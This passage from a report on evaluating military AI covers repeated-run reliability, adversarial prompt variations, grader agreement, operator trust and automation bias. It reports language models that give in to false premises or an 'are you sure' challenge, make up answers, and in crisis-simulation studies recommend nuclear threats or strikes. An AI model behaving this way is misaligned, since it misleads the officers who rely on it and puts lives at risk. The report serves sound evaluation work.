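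The agency then runs each prompt several times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Suppose two models each give acceptable answers 80 per cent of the time. The first always succeeds on four-fifths of the prompts and always fails on the rest. The second has an 80 per cent chance of success on every prompt, so if each prompt is run five times, it succeeds every time on only about a third of the prompts (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Officers could learn which tasks not to give the first model, but they would have to check everything the second one wrote. The agency should therefore report both the average success rate and the share of prompts on which every run was acceptable.

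It should also vary the prompts. O'Brien proposes several of the variations below, and the examples are invented.

| Variation | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "When does the bridge open?" becomes "When can vehicles start crossing?" | The two answers give different times |
| Order | The same three plans, listed in a different order | The model recommends a different plan |
| False premise | "Now that the north bridge is repaired, how long is the route?", when reports show that it is still down | The answer accepts the repair |
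| No answer | A question about a unit that no document mentions | The model supplies an answer anyway |
| Negation | "Which depots, except those in the south, hold diesel?" | The list includes a southern depot |
| Challenge | "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | The model switches to a wrong answer |

Each question with a false premise needs a neutral version for comparison. If the model answers 38 of 40 neutral questions correctly, but only 26 when the same questions contain an officer's mistake, it probably got the other 12 wrong because it agreed with the officer. The neutral score alone would make the model look like a useful check on the staff's assumptions, even though it often fails when those assumptions are wrong.

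A test with unanswerable questions also needs answerable ones, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would pass every unanswerable question. The agency should report how often the model declines to answer unanswerable questions and how often it declines to answer answerable ones. These two rates are much like the detector's recall and false-alarm rate.

Finally, someone has to open every source that the model cites and check that it exists, supports the claim and is still in force. Suppose the model cites 200 passages. Four don't exist, 14 exist but don't support the claim, and six come from orders that the headquarters has since replaced. Of the 200 citations, 98 per cent would pass a check that the source exists, but only 88 per cent would pass all three checks.

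### A good average with a consistent failure

In the invented test, the agency runs 100 prompts five times each.

| Task | Prompts | Answers | Acceptable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | 30 | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Answer a question from one document | 30 | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Draft a routine message | 20 | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| List shortages from a supply table | 12 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
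| Find the rule in force after an order is amended | 8 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 500 | 450 | 90% |

The model averages 90 per cent but fails every question about an amended order, because it always quotes the original without the amendment. It answers those questions consistently, so an officer who asked twice to check would get the same wrong answer.

The average also depends on the mix of tasks. In a fast-moving operation, orders might change every few hours and questions about amendments might make up a quarter of all requests. If the model did as well as before on everything else, its average would fall to about 73 per cent.

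The five runs of each question are clustered, like images from one flight. Even if it counts each of the eight questions only once, the agency can be 90 per cent confident that the model would succeed on no more than about 25 per cent of similar questions. This result is enough to exclude the task from the operating envelope until a new version passes a larger test.

### Measuring agreement between graders

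Two officers may apply the same scoring rules differently. Suppose each of them passes 90 of the same 100 answers. They both pass 84 and both fail four, so they agree on 88 per cent. This sounds good, but two graders who each passed 90 per cent at random would agree on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

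Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 16 answers that at least one officer failed, both failed only four. The officers should discuss the other 12, clarify the rules and grade a fresh sample before anyone relies on the scores.

Developers often save time by having another language model grade the answers. O'Brien considers this suitable for simple tasks with exactly one correct answer, but recommends a jury of human experts for summaries and other work that takes judgement. The grading model also makes errors, so the scores depend on its accuracy as well as on that of the model under test. Suppose it passes 95 per cent of acceptable answers and 40 per cent of unacceptable ones. A model whose answers are acceptable 80 per cent of the time would score 84 per cent, and one at 90 per cent would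 score 89.5 per cent, so a ten-point difference would appear as 5.5 points. Testers can correct for this if experts have graded a sample of the same answers, but the correction may not hold for a new model that makes different kinds of mistake.

### Crisis simulations

Drafting a plan is probably the hardest of these tasks to score, because nobody knows the correct plan. Researchers can still measure whether a model gives the same advice twice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to recommend, in their own words, a response to a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and scored how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated).

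The researchers first altered some ordinary texts to help interpret the scores. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning, and all five models gave answers that differed in meaning. When they set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning still altered the advice. For most of the models, rewording could have a larger effect than the randomness did. A headquarters therefore can't make a model's advice dependable just by lowering the temperature, because two officers will phrase the same question differently.

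These scores measure how much recommendations differ, and two different recommendations could both be sound. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, each with a fixed set of options and no correct answer. The researchers gave each model every prompt five times and shuffled the options each time. In scenarios about escalating a crisis, a model chose the same option all five times on only 43 per cent of prompts.

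The 43 per cent figure makes the models look more erratic than they were on a single run. A model that chose its most frequent answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt would give the same answer all five times on about 44 per cent of prompts. It would give at least four matching answers on about 84 per cent, but Jensen and colleagues measured 67 per cent. The models were therefore probably consistent on some prompts and very inconsistent on others, and a staff would need to know which. Because the order of the options changed on every run, the 43 per cent also reflects any tendency to choose an option for its position in the list, as well as randomness.

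Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers were to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Seven of the eight models gave such answers most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues point out that advising different countries differently may be strategically appropriate, and their design can't test whether it is. Developers have released newer models since, so these percentages are not current rates for the models staff officers use.

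A prompt's wording can also influence the results of longer simulations. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states through nuclear crises over many turns. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models sometimes reduced their violence under pressure, but never made concessions or withdrew. One of Payne's scenarios told the model that defeat meant the destruction of its political system and that "all options must be considered". A model's choices in that scenario are partly a response to that wording, so testers should also run the scenario with neutral wording.

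Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating runs, shuffling the options, varying the countries involved and testing related subjects separately. A staff that doesn't work in English should also test in its own language. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

### Public benchmarks and the Pentagon's planned test harness

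Suppliers often advertise a model's scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. O'Brien likens benchmarks to developmental testing and considers them useful for comparing models in a repeatable way. But the questions may have leaked into a model's training data, a problem called contamination.

A benchmark also becomes less useful when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, which is called saturation. On a 200-question benchmark, scores of 97 and 98.5 per cent differ by three questions, and chance or a few faulty questions could explain the difference.

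Even a new and difficult benchmark may have little in common with a staff's work. Public questions can't include classified reports, and they rarely require a model to reconcile an order with two amendments and a slide full of local abbreviations. O'Brien also cites research in which models that scored well on reasoning benchmarks failed simple reasoning problems. She advises evaluators to write their own questions. Evaluators should then run these questions where the supplier can't keep a copy.

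In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. The software would connect to any supplier's model, run tests on it, score the answers and report the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), it would have to work on classified networks, simulate poor communications and automatically attack models with hostile prompts. It would also let experts compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

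The second part of the request was for a method of writing benchmarks for particular missions, covering unclassified, secret and top secret work. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that the method should break each mission into measurable tasks, define the scoring and set baselines with open models. The benchmarks should be hard for suppliers to game. Peck reports in Military Times that the notice also required results that decision makers could easily understand and act on.

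The harness the government wanted to buy would address most of the weaknesses of public benchmarks. Proposals were due on 24 March, but there appears to have been no public announcement of a contract or a working harness since. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). If the data stay private, contamination should be less of a problem, but a headquarters would still have to test models on its own tasks.

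### The 2026 trial of replacement models

In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon had to compare language models quickly because it had given itself six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. It had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contractual limits on military use of the models. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes the resulting trial based on an unnamed senior defence official's account. From the start of March, 25 "power users" across five theatre commands compared models from companies including OpenAI and Google on a platform separate from the Maven Smart System.

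The official said that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that adjusting the prompts for each model helped to get the best results from it. This makes a fair comparison difficult. Identical prompts favour whichever model their author was used to, and Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Anthropic's Claude Code. Prompts tailored to each model show what it can do for a skilled user, which may be more than an ordinary officer would get from it. Testers could use both kinds of prompt and report the results separately.

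The official declined to share metrics or rankings, but said that the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation. It does not appear to have done so. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He added that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael gave no figures for these comparisons, and he was defending a decision the department had already made. But in March, an IT contractor had told Military Times that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The contractor's account is one person's impression, and both accounts concern versions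 that may have changed since.

User preferences are useful evidence about speed and convenience, but users can prefer a model that agrees with their mistakes. Twenty-five people are also too few to show which of two models is preferred when the result is close. If 16 of them preferred one model, the margin of error on that 64 per cent would be about 19 points, so the result would be consistent with an even split. Heavy users of AI are probably better than most officers at writing prompts and spotting errors, so their experience may not apply to a typical staff.

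A model may also perform differently on the platform the staff will use. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks) or connect GenAI.mil to an email inbox. The invented headquarters could get a more informative comparison by hiding the models' names, giving ordinary staff officers the same sampled tasks on its own network, and having other officers grade the answers against rules written beforehand.

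## Testing whether operators know when the model is right

Users can like a model, as Maven's users liked ChatGPT, without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For the purposes of a test, operators understand a model if they can predict where it will succeed, notice when it leaves its operating envelope, and act on that. An analyst at the invented headquarters should know that the detector does well over clear desert but misses two launchers in five over snow. When snow appears in the images, she should stop assuming that no alert means empty ground, and check the images herself.

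Testers need several methods because an operator can have one of these abilities without the others. An analyst may have read about snow in the handbook but fail to notice the first thin covering at dusk. Another may notice it but keep working through the alerts because nobody has told him he can stop.

### What the American manual asks for

The Department of Defense manual on testing AI includes criteria for users as well as for the system. The table pairs four of them with measurements the test agency could make.

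| The manual's criterion | Measurement in the launcher test |
|---|---|
| How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected envelope | Analysts predict whether the detector will be right, over both desert and snow |
| Whether there is confidence between user and system, including the user's ability to interpret its decisions | Testers record which right and wrong alerts the analysts accept, and ask about trust separately |
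| Whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, to prevent unintended results | Testers insert known failures into a realistic shift |
| Whether the instructions and resources for users are good enough | Analysts answer questions about the detector's limits after the usual training |

Another criterion is how effective the human-machine team is, which testers can't establish by testing single operators. The manual sets no pass marks for any of these criteria and lets testers choose their methods. It excludes generative AI, but the same measurements work for a staff officer using a language model.

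The confidence criterion could mislead a careless tester, because analysts who believed every alert would show plenty of confidence. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) distinguish trust, a user's state of mind, from trustworthiness, how far the system deserves that trust in a given setting. Alexander worked at the Pentagon's operational testing office, and Razin at a research institute that advises the Pentagon. They argue that testers should look for a match between the two, known as calibrated trust, and warn that suppliers generally have an interest in maximizing trust. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing also recommends measuring calibrated trust during development, when design changes cost less.

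### Predicting whether the model will be right

In this method, the analyst sees an image without the model's answer and states the probability that the model will get it right. Testers can score these predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the model was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better.

Suppose the agency uses 100 launcher images, half from clear desert, where the detector finds 96 per cent of launchers, and half from snow, where it finds 60 per cent. One analyst answers "78 per cent" every time, the correct average, and scores about 0.17. Another answers "95 per cent" for desert and "60 per cent" for snow, and scores about 0.14. Although the gap is small, someone who knew only the exact rates for desert and snow could not expect to score better than 0.14.

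A good score may mean only that the analyst can tell which images are difficult for people. The agency should therefore include images that are easy for people but hard for the model, such as a launcher in plain view on a snowfield. An analyst who can predict a model's behaviour may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had about 3,800 online participants, all civilians, estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its outputs better but were worse at detecting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information.

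### Recording which outputs operators accept

A more direct method is to give operators outputs that the testers know to be right or wrong, and record which ones the operators accept. In an invented example, two operators see the same 100 alerts, 70 of them right and 30 wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 66 of 70 (94%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 27 of 30 (90%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
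| Correct decisions | 69 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Signal-detection score | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Operator A accepts more of the correct alerts, but only because A accepts nearly every alert. Someone who accepted all 100 without looking would make 70 correct decisions, one more than A.

The signal-detection score, which psychologists call d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well a person separates right outputs from wrong ones. Imagine that every alert gives the operator some impression of how sound it is. Right alerts tend to seem sounder than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap. The score is the distance between the average impression of a right alert and that of a wrong one, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. An operator who can't tell them apart at all scores 0. The formula is

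d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. For A this gives 1.58 − 1.28, or 0.3. For B it gives 1.07 − (−0.84), or 1.9. Put another way, if each operator saw one right and one wrong alert side by side and had to pick the right one, A would succeed about 58 per cent of the time and B about 91 per cent. A coin toss would succeed 50 per cent of the time.

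With only thirty wrong alerts, the margin of error is about ±0.8 for A's score and ±0.6 for B's. A may therefore have no ability to spot wrong alerts, but B clearly has some.

Rejecting a right alert is also an error. Suppose operator C accepts only 35 of the right alerts and one of the wrong ones. C's score is 1.8, almost the same as B's, so C is about as good at telling right alerts from wrong ones. But C needs much more evidence before accepting an alert, and rejects 35 launchers that the model had found, compared with B's ten. This caution wastes half of the model's right alerts if accepting one means a second look at the image, but C may be the better operator if it means a missile launch. The agency should report both acceptance rates next to the score, because the score alone doesn't show this difference.

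Unwarranted distrust is a particular risk when targets are rare. Razin and Alexander cite research in which users did not begin to trust a system that performed below roughly 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the task. When one image in 100 shows a launcher, only about 15 per cent of the detector's alerts are right. Analysts might well give up on it, although its 585 alerts contain 90 of the 100 launchers in 10,000 images. If B kept the same acceptance rates in that search area, 44 per cent of the alerts B accepted would be right. For A, it would be 16 per cent, barely above the 15 per cent if A accepted every alert.

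An analyst who accepts an alert isn't always relying on the model, because she may have already seen the launcher herself. Testers can tell the difference by asking for her answer before showing her the model's, then looking at the cases where the two differ. In those cases, an analyst who relies on the model appropriately switches when the model is right and keeps her answer when it is wrong. Committing to an answer first may make analysts more careful than they would be on an ordinary shift, so the agency might ask for one on only half the images.

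### Inserting known failures

Analysts grading 100 alerts know that they are looking for mistakes. On a night shift they have other work, and most of the time nothing unusual is happening. To test whether they notice a failure then, the agency can replay a recorded shift through the normal screens and insert prepared faults. Airport security does something similar, with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

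For the launcher detector, the faults might include a run of snow images, a camera clock error that puts every position 80 metres out, and a frozen data link that keeps showing the same empty hillside. For the language model, the agency can use a failure from the earlier test, in which the model always quoted an amended order without its amendment. The testers record whether the operator noticed each fault, how long it took and what he or she did next. They also have to count interventions when nothing was wrong, because an analyst who stopped using the detector every hour would catch every fault but get very little work done.

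If analysts catch nine of 12 inserted faults, they have caught 75 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. Adding many more faults to each shift would narrow that range but make the test less realistic, because people soon learn to expect a failure every few minutes. It is better to insert a few faults per shift, across many shifts and analysts. The method still covers only the failures that somebody thought to insert. Testers should also use it only on recorded or simulated missions, unless they are certain they can withdraw a false report before anyone acts on it.

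### Questions about limits, and questions about trust

A written test is the cheapest way to check what operators know. Questions might cover the conditions in which the detector failed its pass mark, or the fraction of alerts to expect to be right when launchers are rare. The score is the share of correct answers. If 18 of 20 analysts get the same question wrong, the handbook probably explains the point badly, which is also evidence on the manual's criterion about instructions. A written test can't show whether an analyst who knows that snow is a problem will recognise it on a poor screen at four in the morning.

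In trust questionnaires, users rate statements such as "I can rely on this system". Razin and Alexander count more than 60 published scales for trust in automation, robots and computers, and find that they vary widely in quality. Some give a single trust score, while others score separate parts of trust, such as whether the user thinks the system is capable and whether they think it serves their goals, which helps to explain a low score. Short questionnaires suit repeated use during a task, and long ones suit the gaps between missions, though tired people give worse answers.

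Operators A and B could both give the detector five out of seven for trust, even though A accepted 27 false alerts and B only six. A might mean that the detector is usually right, and B that its mistakes are easy to spot. People may also act against their stated opinion. Razin and Alexander describe experiments suggesting that, under stress, people will follow a robot into danger even when they don't trust it. They recommend combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour and physical responses. A questionnaire is still useful for finding out why an operator rejects good alerts, which can't be learned from acceptance counts.

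The US Army has been trying to combine these methods with soldiers. Its Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory collected measures of trust from over 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock battles and simulations, according to Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. The work, part of a Pentagon effort on calibrated trust that began in 2023, produced a questionnaire specifically for AI weapons. Researchers also joined soldiers on a live exercise, recorded problems as they arose, and rebuilt the exercise as a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. This is a good way to get both realism and repetition. However, the presentation focused on how to collect data, so it doesn't show whether soldiers who report more trust are better at spotting errors.

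### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armed forces had to deal with misplaced trust in machines long before machine learning. The best-known case is Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American fighter for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a battery wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Patriot's software followed programmed rules rather than a learned model, but its operators, like the analysts at the invented headquarters, had to decide whether an output was right.

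The operators had good reasons to think Patriot would be right. It appears to have shot down all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. But the Army Research Laboratory, which reviewed the human side of the incidents, put the rate of friendly fire at 18 per cent of engagements, or two in 11, and called it unacceptable. As Razin and Alexander describe the events, the operators had the time and ability to examine the tracks, conclude that they weren't missiles, and stop the engagement. They didn't, because their training had taught them to trust the system even when it reported something unusual.

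The tests before the war gave little practice at recognising such an error. They included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties over Iraq, many with features missing from the tests. The operators couldn't tell that Patriot had left what this report calls its operating envelope.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view. According to SpaceNews, it found that Patriot operated mostly on its own and that crews were trained to trust its software. SpaceNews also reported that the task force called for more operator involvement, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, replied that the report showed the system had performed as designed. Both can be true, because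 a system can meet its specification and still be dangerous with the crews who use it.

Operator understanding was not the only cause of the deaths. The task force also found that the equipment that identifies coalition aircraft as friendly had performed very poorly, and Razin and Alexander say that removing any one of several contributing factors would have prevented the deaths. The published counts cover only engagements, so they leave out crews that looked at a false track and correctly held fire. Without those cases, we can't calculate a signal-detection score for the crews.

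The problem took much longer to fix than to identify. In its report for the 2013 fiscal year, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote that Patriot training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements".

### Automation bias in nine countries

Patriot is a single case with several causes, whereas an experiment can vary one factor at a time. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest such experiment on a military task. Survey companies recruited about 9,000 adults from the general public, not soldiers, with 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France.

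Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft under time limits of ten or seven seconds, with parts of each aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The source of the advice and whether it was right were both random. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

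Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and their results fit that prediction. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. The last figure comes from a curve fitted to all the data, and few participants were near the top of the index. Only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

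Changing an answer is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it includes taking good advice. A participant who changed two answers in ten might have corrected two mistakes or made two. A supplementary analysis comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance by comparing answers changed from wrong to right with answers changed from right to wrong. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. People who know more about AI therefore seem to make better choices about when to follow it, although they may also differ from others in other ways.

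Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right, so people who are good at the task rely on the AI less. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people about 2 percentage points more likely to change their answers, even though the advice was no better, and this effect was stronger among those who already trusted AI. The effect is small, but it suggests that when a headquarters introduces a model with a test report, the report itself can increase reliance on the model, including in conditions that the test didn't cover.

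Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who would identify aircraft. That may be right for a quick judgement about a picture. It is less convincing for an analyst who has used one detector every night for months and seen where it goes wrong, because the participants completed only ten rounds and had no such history with their adviser.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

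Suppliers often propose to solve the problem by having the model explain its answers. The detector might outline the pixels that most affected its answer, and a language model might list its reasons. Razin and Alexander call it a myth that more transparency automatically leads to more trust, and their review gives little reason to expect it to reliably make trust better calibrated either. Explanations add to the operator's workload and can mislead if they oversimplify the model's reasoning. Many users don't examine explanations critically, and can be reassured just by having one.

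Several experiments support this, mostly with civilians. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had online participants judge product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of an American army base, with help from an automated aid. After seeing it make mistakes, the students distrusted even a reliable aid. Those who learned why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

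Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In an experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), volunteers directed several simulated uncrewed vehicles while software recommended plans. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked information such as the commander's intent. Participants chose better when the software showed its reasoning and uncertainty, and their workload did not measurably increase. Seeing the reasoning probably helped because participants could check it against the information the software lacked. An analyst has much less to check when a model only outlines some pixels in an image.

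Showing a model's confidence seems more useful than explaining its predictions, under certain conditions. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) put 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw a continually updated confidence figure had fewer stalls caused by ice than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that online participants predicting people's incomes followed a model more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. To improve on the model, participants needed information it lacked, and when its confidence was low they were mostly guessing too.

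The display also has to be well calibrated. In the Air Force experiment with the missile detector, an analyst who followed the 90 per cent confidence figure would have accepted outputs that were right about a quarter of the time. Before the headquarters turns the display on, the test agency should therefore compare which outputs operators accept with and without it, including on images from outside the envelope.

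Another option is to make operators think before they see the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that required people to decide first, wait, or ask for the AI's advice. The 199 participants, recruited online, accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs but liked the designs less, so a headquarters that judged displays by user satisfaction would probably choose the wrong one.

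### What training changes

The best-supported kind of training lets operators experience the model's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 civilian participants run a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information behind its advice, but still not all of it. The study was small, and it measured performance soon after training, so it doesn't show whether the habit of checking lasts through months of correct advice.

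General lessons about AI appear to reduce over-reliance less than practice with the particular model. Chiang and Yin (2022) gave members of the public different tutorials before they made decisions with a machine learning model's help. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task. It made no difference to those who were poor at it, presumably because they had no better answer of their own. The headquarters' analysts therefore need to stay skilled at finding launchers without the detector.

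Razin and Alexander recommend that operators start with small or low-risk tasks, learn the operating envelope during training, and take on the system's functions one at a time in simulation. They expect this gradual approach to limit what psychologists call contagion, in which a failure in one function lowers trust in unrelated ones. For example, an analyst who has seen the data link freeze may start to doubt unrelated detections. The advice is sensible, but the research they cite gives better evidence that contagion occurs than that gradual training limits it. An update that changes where the model fails can also make what operators learned out of date.

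The agency should test operators before and after training with fresh sets of alerts, and count both the wrong alerts they accept and the right alerts they reject. Suppose operator A takes a course that mainly warns about AI mistakes. Afterwards A accepts only 14 of 30 wrong alerts, down from 27, and the instructor reports that the course has almost halved automation bias. But A also accepts only 42 of 70 right alerts, down from 66. A's signal-detection score, which measures how well A distinguishes right alerts from wrong ones, is still about 0.3, and A now makes 58 correct decisions out of 100, down from 69.

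## Testing whether a staff works better with the model

The analyst who judges an alert is the first of several people to handle it. Before a detection reaches the commander, it passes through a log, a summary, a target list and a map, and the analyst's doubts can be lost at any of these steps. In the invented headquarters, one detection might be passed along like this.

| Time | Who handles it | What they pass on | Stated chance of a launcher |
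|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Detector | A box around a vehicle at the edge of a snowy wood | 90% |
| 02:14 | Analyst | "Possible launcher. One image, snow, partly hidden" | 50% |
| 02:30 | Watch officer | "Launcher", in a database with a field for vehicle type but none for confidence | None |
| 04:00 | Language model | "A launcher is operating north of the river", in a summary of the night's reports | None |
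| 05:15 | Targeting section | Target number three, with a position | None |
| 06:00 | Briefing officer | A red symbol on the commander's map | None |

The analyst knew that the detector's confidence runs too high in snow, and she correctly lowered the figure. The watch officer filled in the fields he had, and the language model summarised an entry that already listed a "launcher" without qualification. Each of them could pass an individual test, and the commander would still treat an even chance of a launcher as a fact.

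The loss matters more when a plan depends on several detections. If three launchers on the map each have a 50 per cent chance of being real, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are real is one in eight. Retelling may also lead an intelligence officer who finds the same launcher in both the database and the summary to count them as two separate reports. If a second, independent report were three times as likely if the launcher was there as if it was not, it would raise the chance from 50 to 75 per cent. The summary only repeats the first alert, so the chance should stay at 50 per cent.

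Testers can find where the doubt disappears by tagging detections and asking each person who receives one to write down the chance that it is right. Suppose they tag 40, of which 20 are real. An analyst who answers "50 per cent" each time has a Brier score of 0.25. A commander who answers "90 per cent" for the same 40 has a worse score of 0.41. The headquarters can then change the form or habit behind the handover where the score rises most.

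### Designing the staff test

The test agency compares how the staff alone, the model alone and both together perform on the same scenario to learn whether the model helps the staff as a whole. Without the model-alone runs, the agency couldn't tell whether the staff was improving the model's work or making it worse.

A staff that has run a scenario once knows where the launchers are, so the agency could write two versions of similar difficulty. Each of 12 staffs would run one version with the model and the other without it. Half would start with the model, so that practice favours neither arrangement, and each version would be used equally often with and without the model. Each staff counts as one comparison, however many plans it writes. If nine of the 12 do better with the model, the evidence is weak, because a result at least that good would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the model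 made no difference. For ten of 12, the figure is about 2 per cent. Few forces can spare 12 staffs for this, and a smaller test can detect only a large effect.

A staff and a model can work together in many ways. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a drone that scouts roads for mines and a ground vehicle that follows. In some versions, a person had to approve the AI's reading of the images. In others, the AI could overrule the person, or the two divided the work by terrain. Changing only this arrangement significantly changed travel times and mine strikes, and some combinations performed outside the range between people alone and AI alone. The ranking of some arrangements also changed on a larger map with the same density of mines. The simulation used software rules to represent people, so the size of these effects may not carry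 over to real staffs. But the agency should at least test the workflow that the headquarters intends to use.

A test could also compare two workflows. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) describes this design for a simulated spill. In one condition, the incident commander could only accept or reject a complete plan from the AI agents. In another condition, three human experts worked with the agents throughout.

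The agency plants errors in the scenario, such as an order that a later one replaces or a bridge that the map wrongly shows as open. Errors in the source documents affect all three arrangements, which allows a fair comparison. The agency reports errors in the model's output separately because they can only affect a staff that has the model. It also counts correct entries that the staff changed to wrong ones.

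Each staff works some problems at normal speed and others in half the time. A model that drafts a plan in seconds leaves the staff with more to check, and a hurried staff is likely to skip checking it. Partway through, the agency cuts off the model without warning and measures how long the staff takes to issue its next correct order. The staff may lose only a few minutes if it kept its own map, but it may have to start again if everything was in the model's workspace.

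Experienced officers from another headquarters then grade the plans against rules written beforehand, as they would for any generated text. A clerk first puts every plan into the same template to hide who wrote it. The officers also guess each plan's origin, and if they are right much more often than chance, the template has not hidden it well enough. They should grade a plan on what its authors could have known rather than how it turned out, because a bad plan sometimes works.

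Invented results might look like this.

| | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade for the plan, out of 10 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Planted errors caught in source documents, of 20 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| Time to a finished plan | 95 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 minutes |

The staff writes better plans with the model than alone, and in about half the time. But it catches fewer errors, perhaps because officers checked the model's draft and stopped reading the orders. The plans are also slightly worse than the ones the model wrote by itself. A test that compared only the staff alone and the staff with the model, and only on grades and time, would not have shown either problem.

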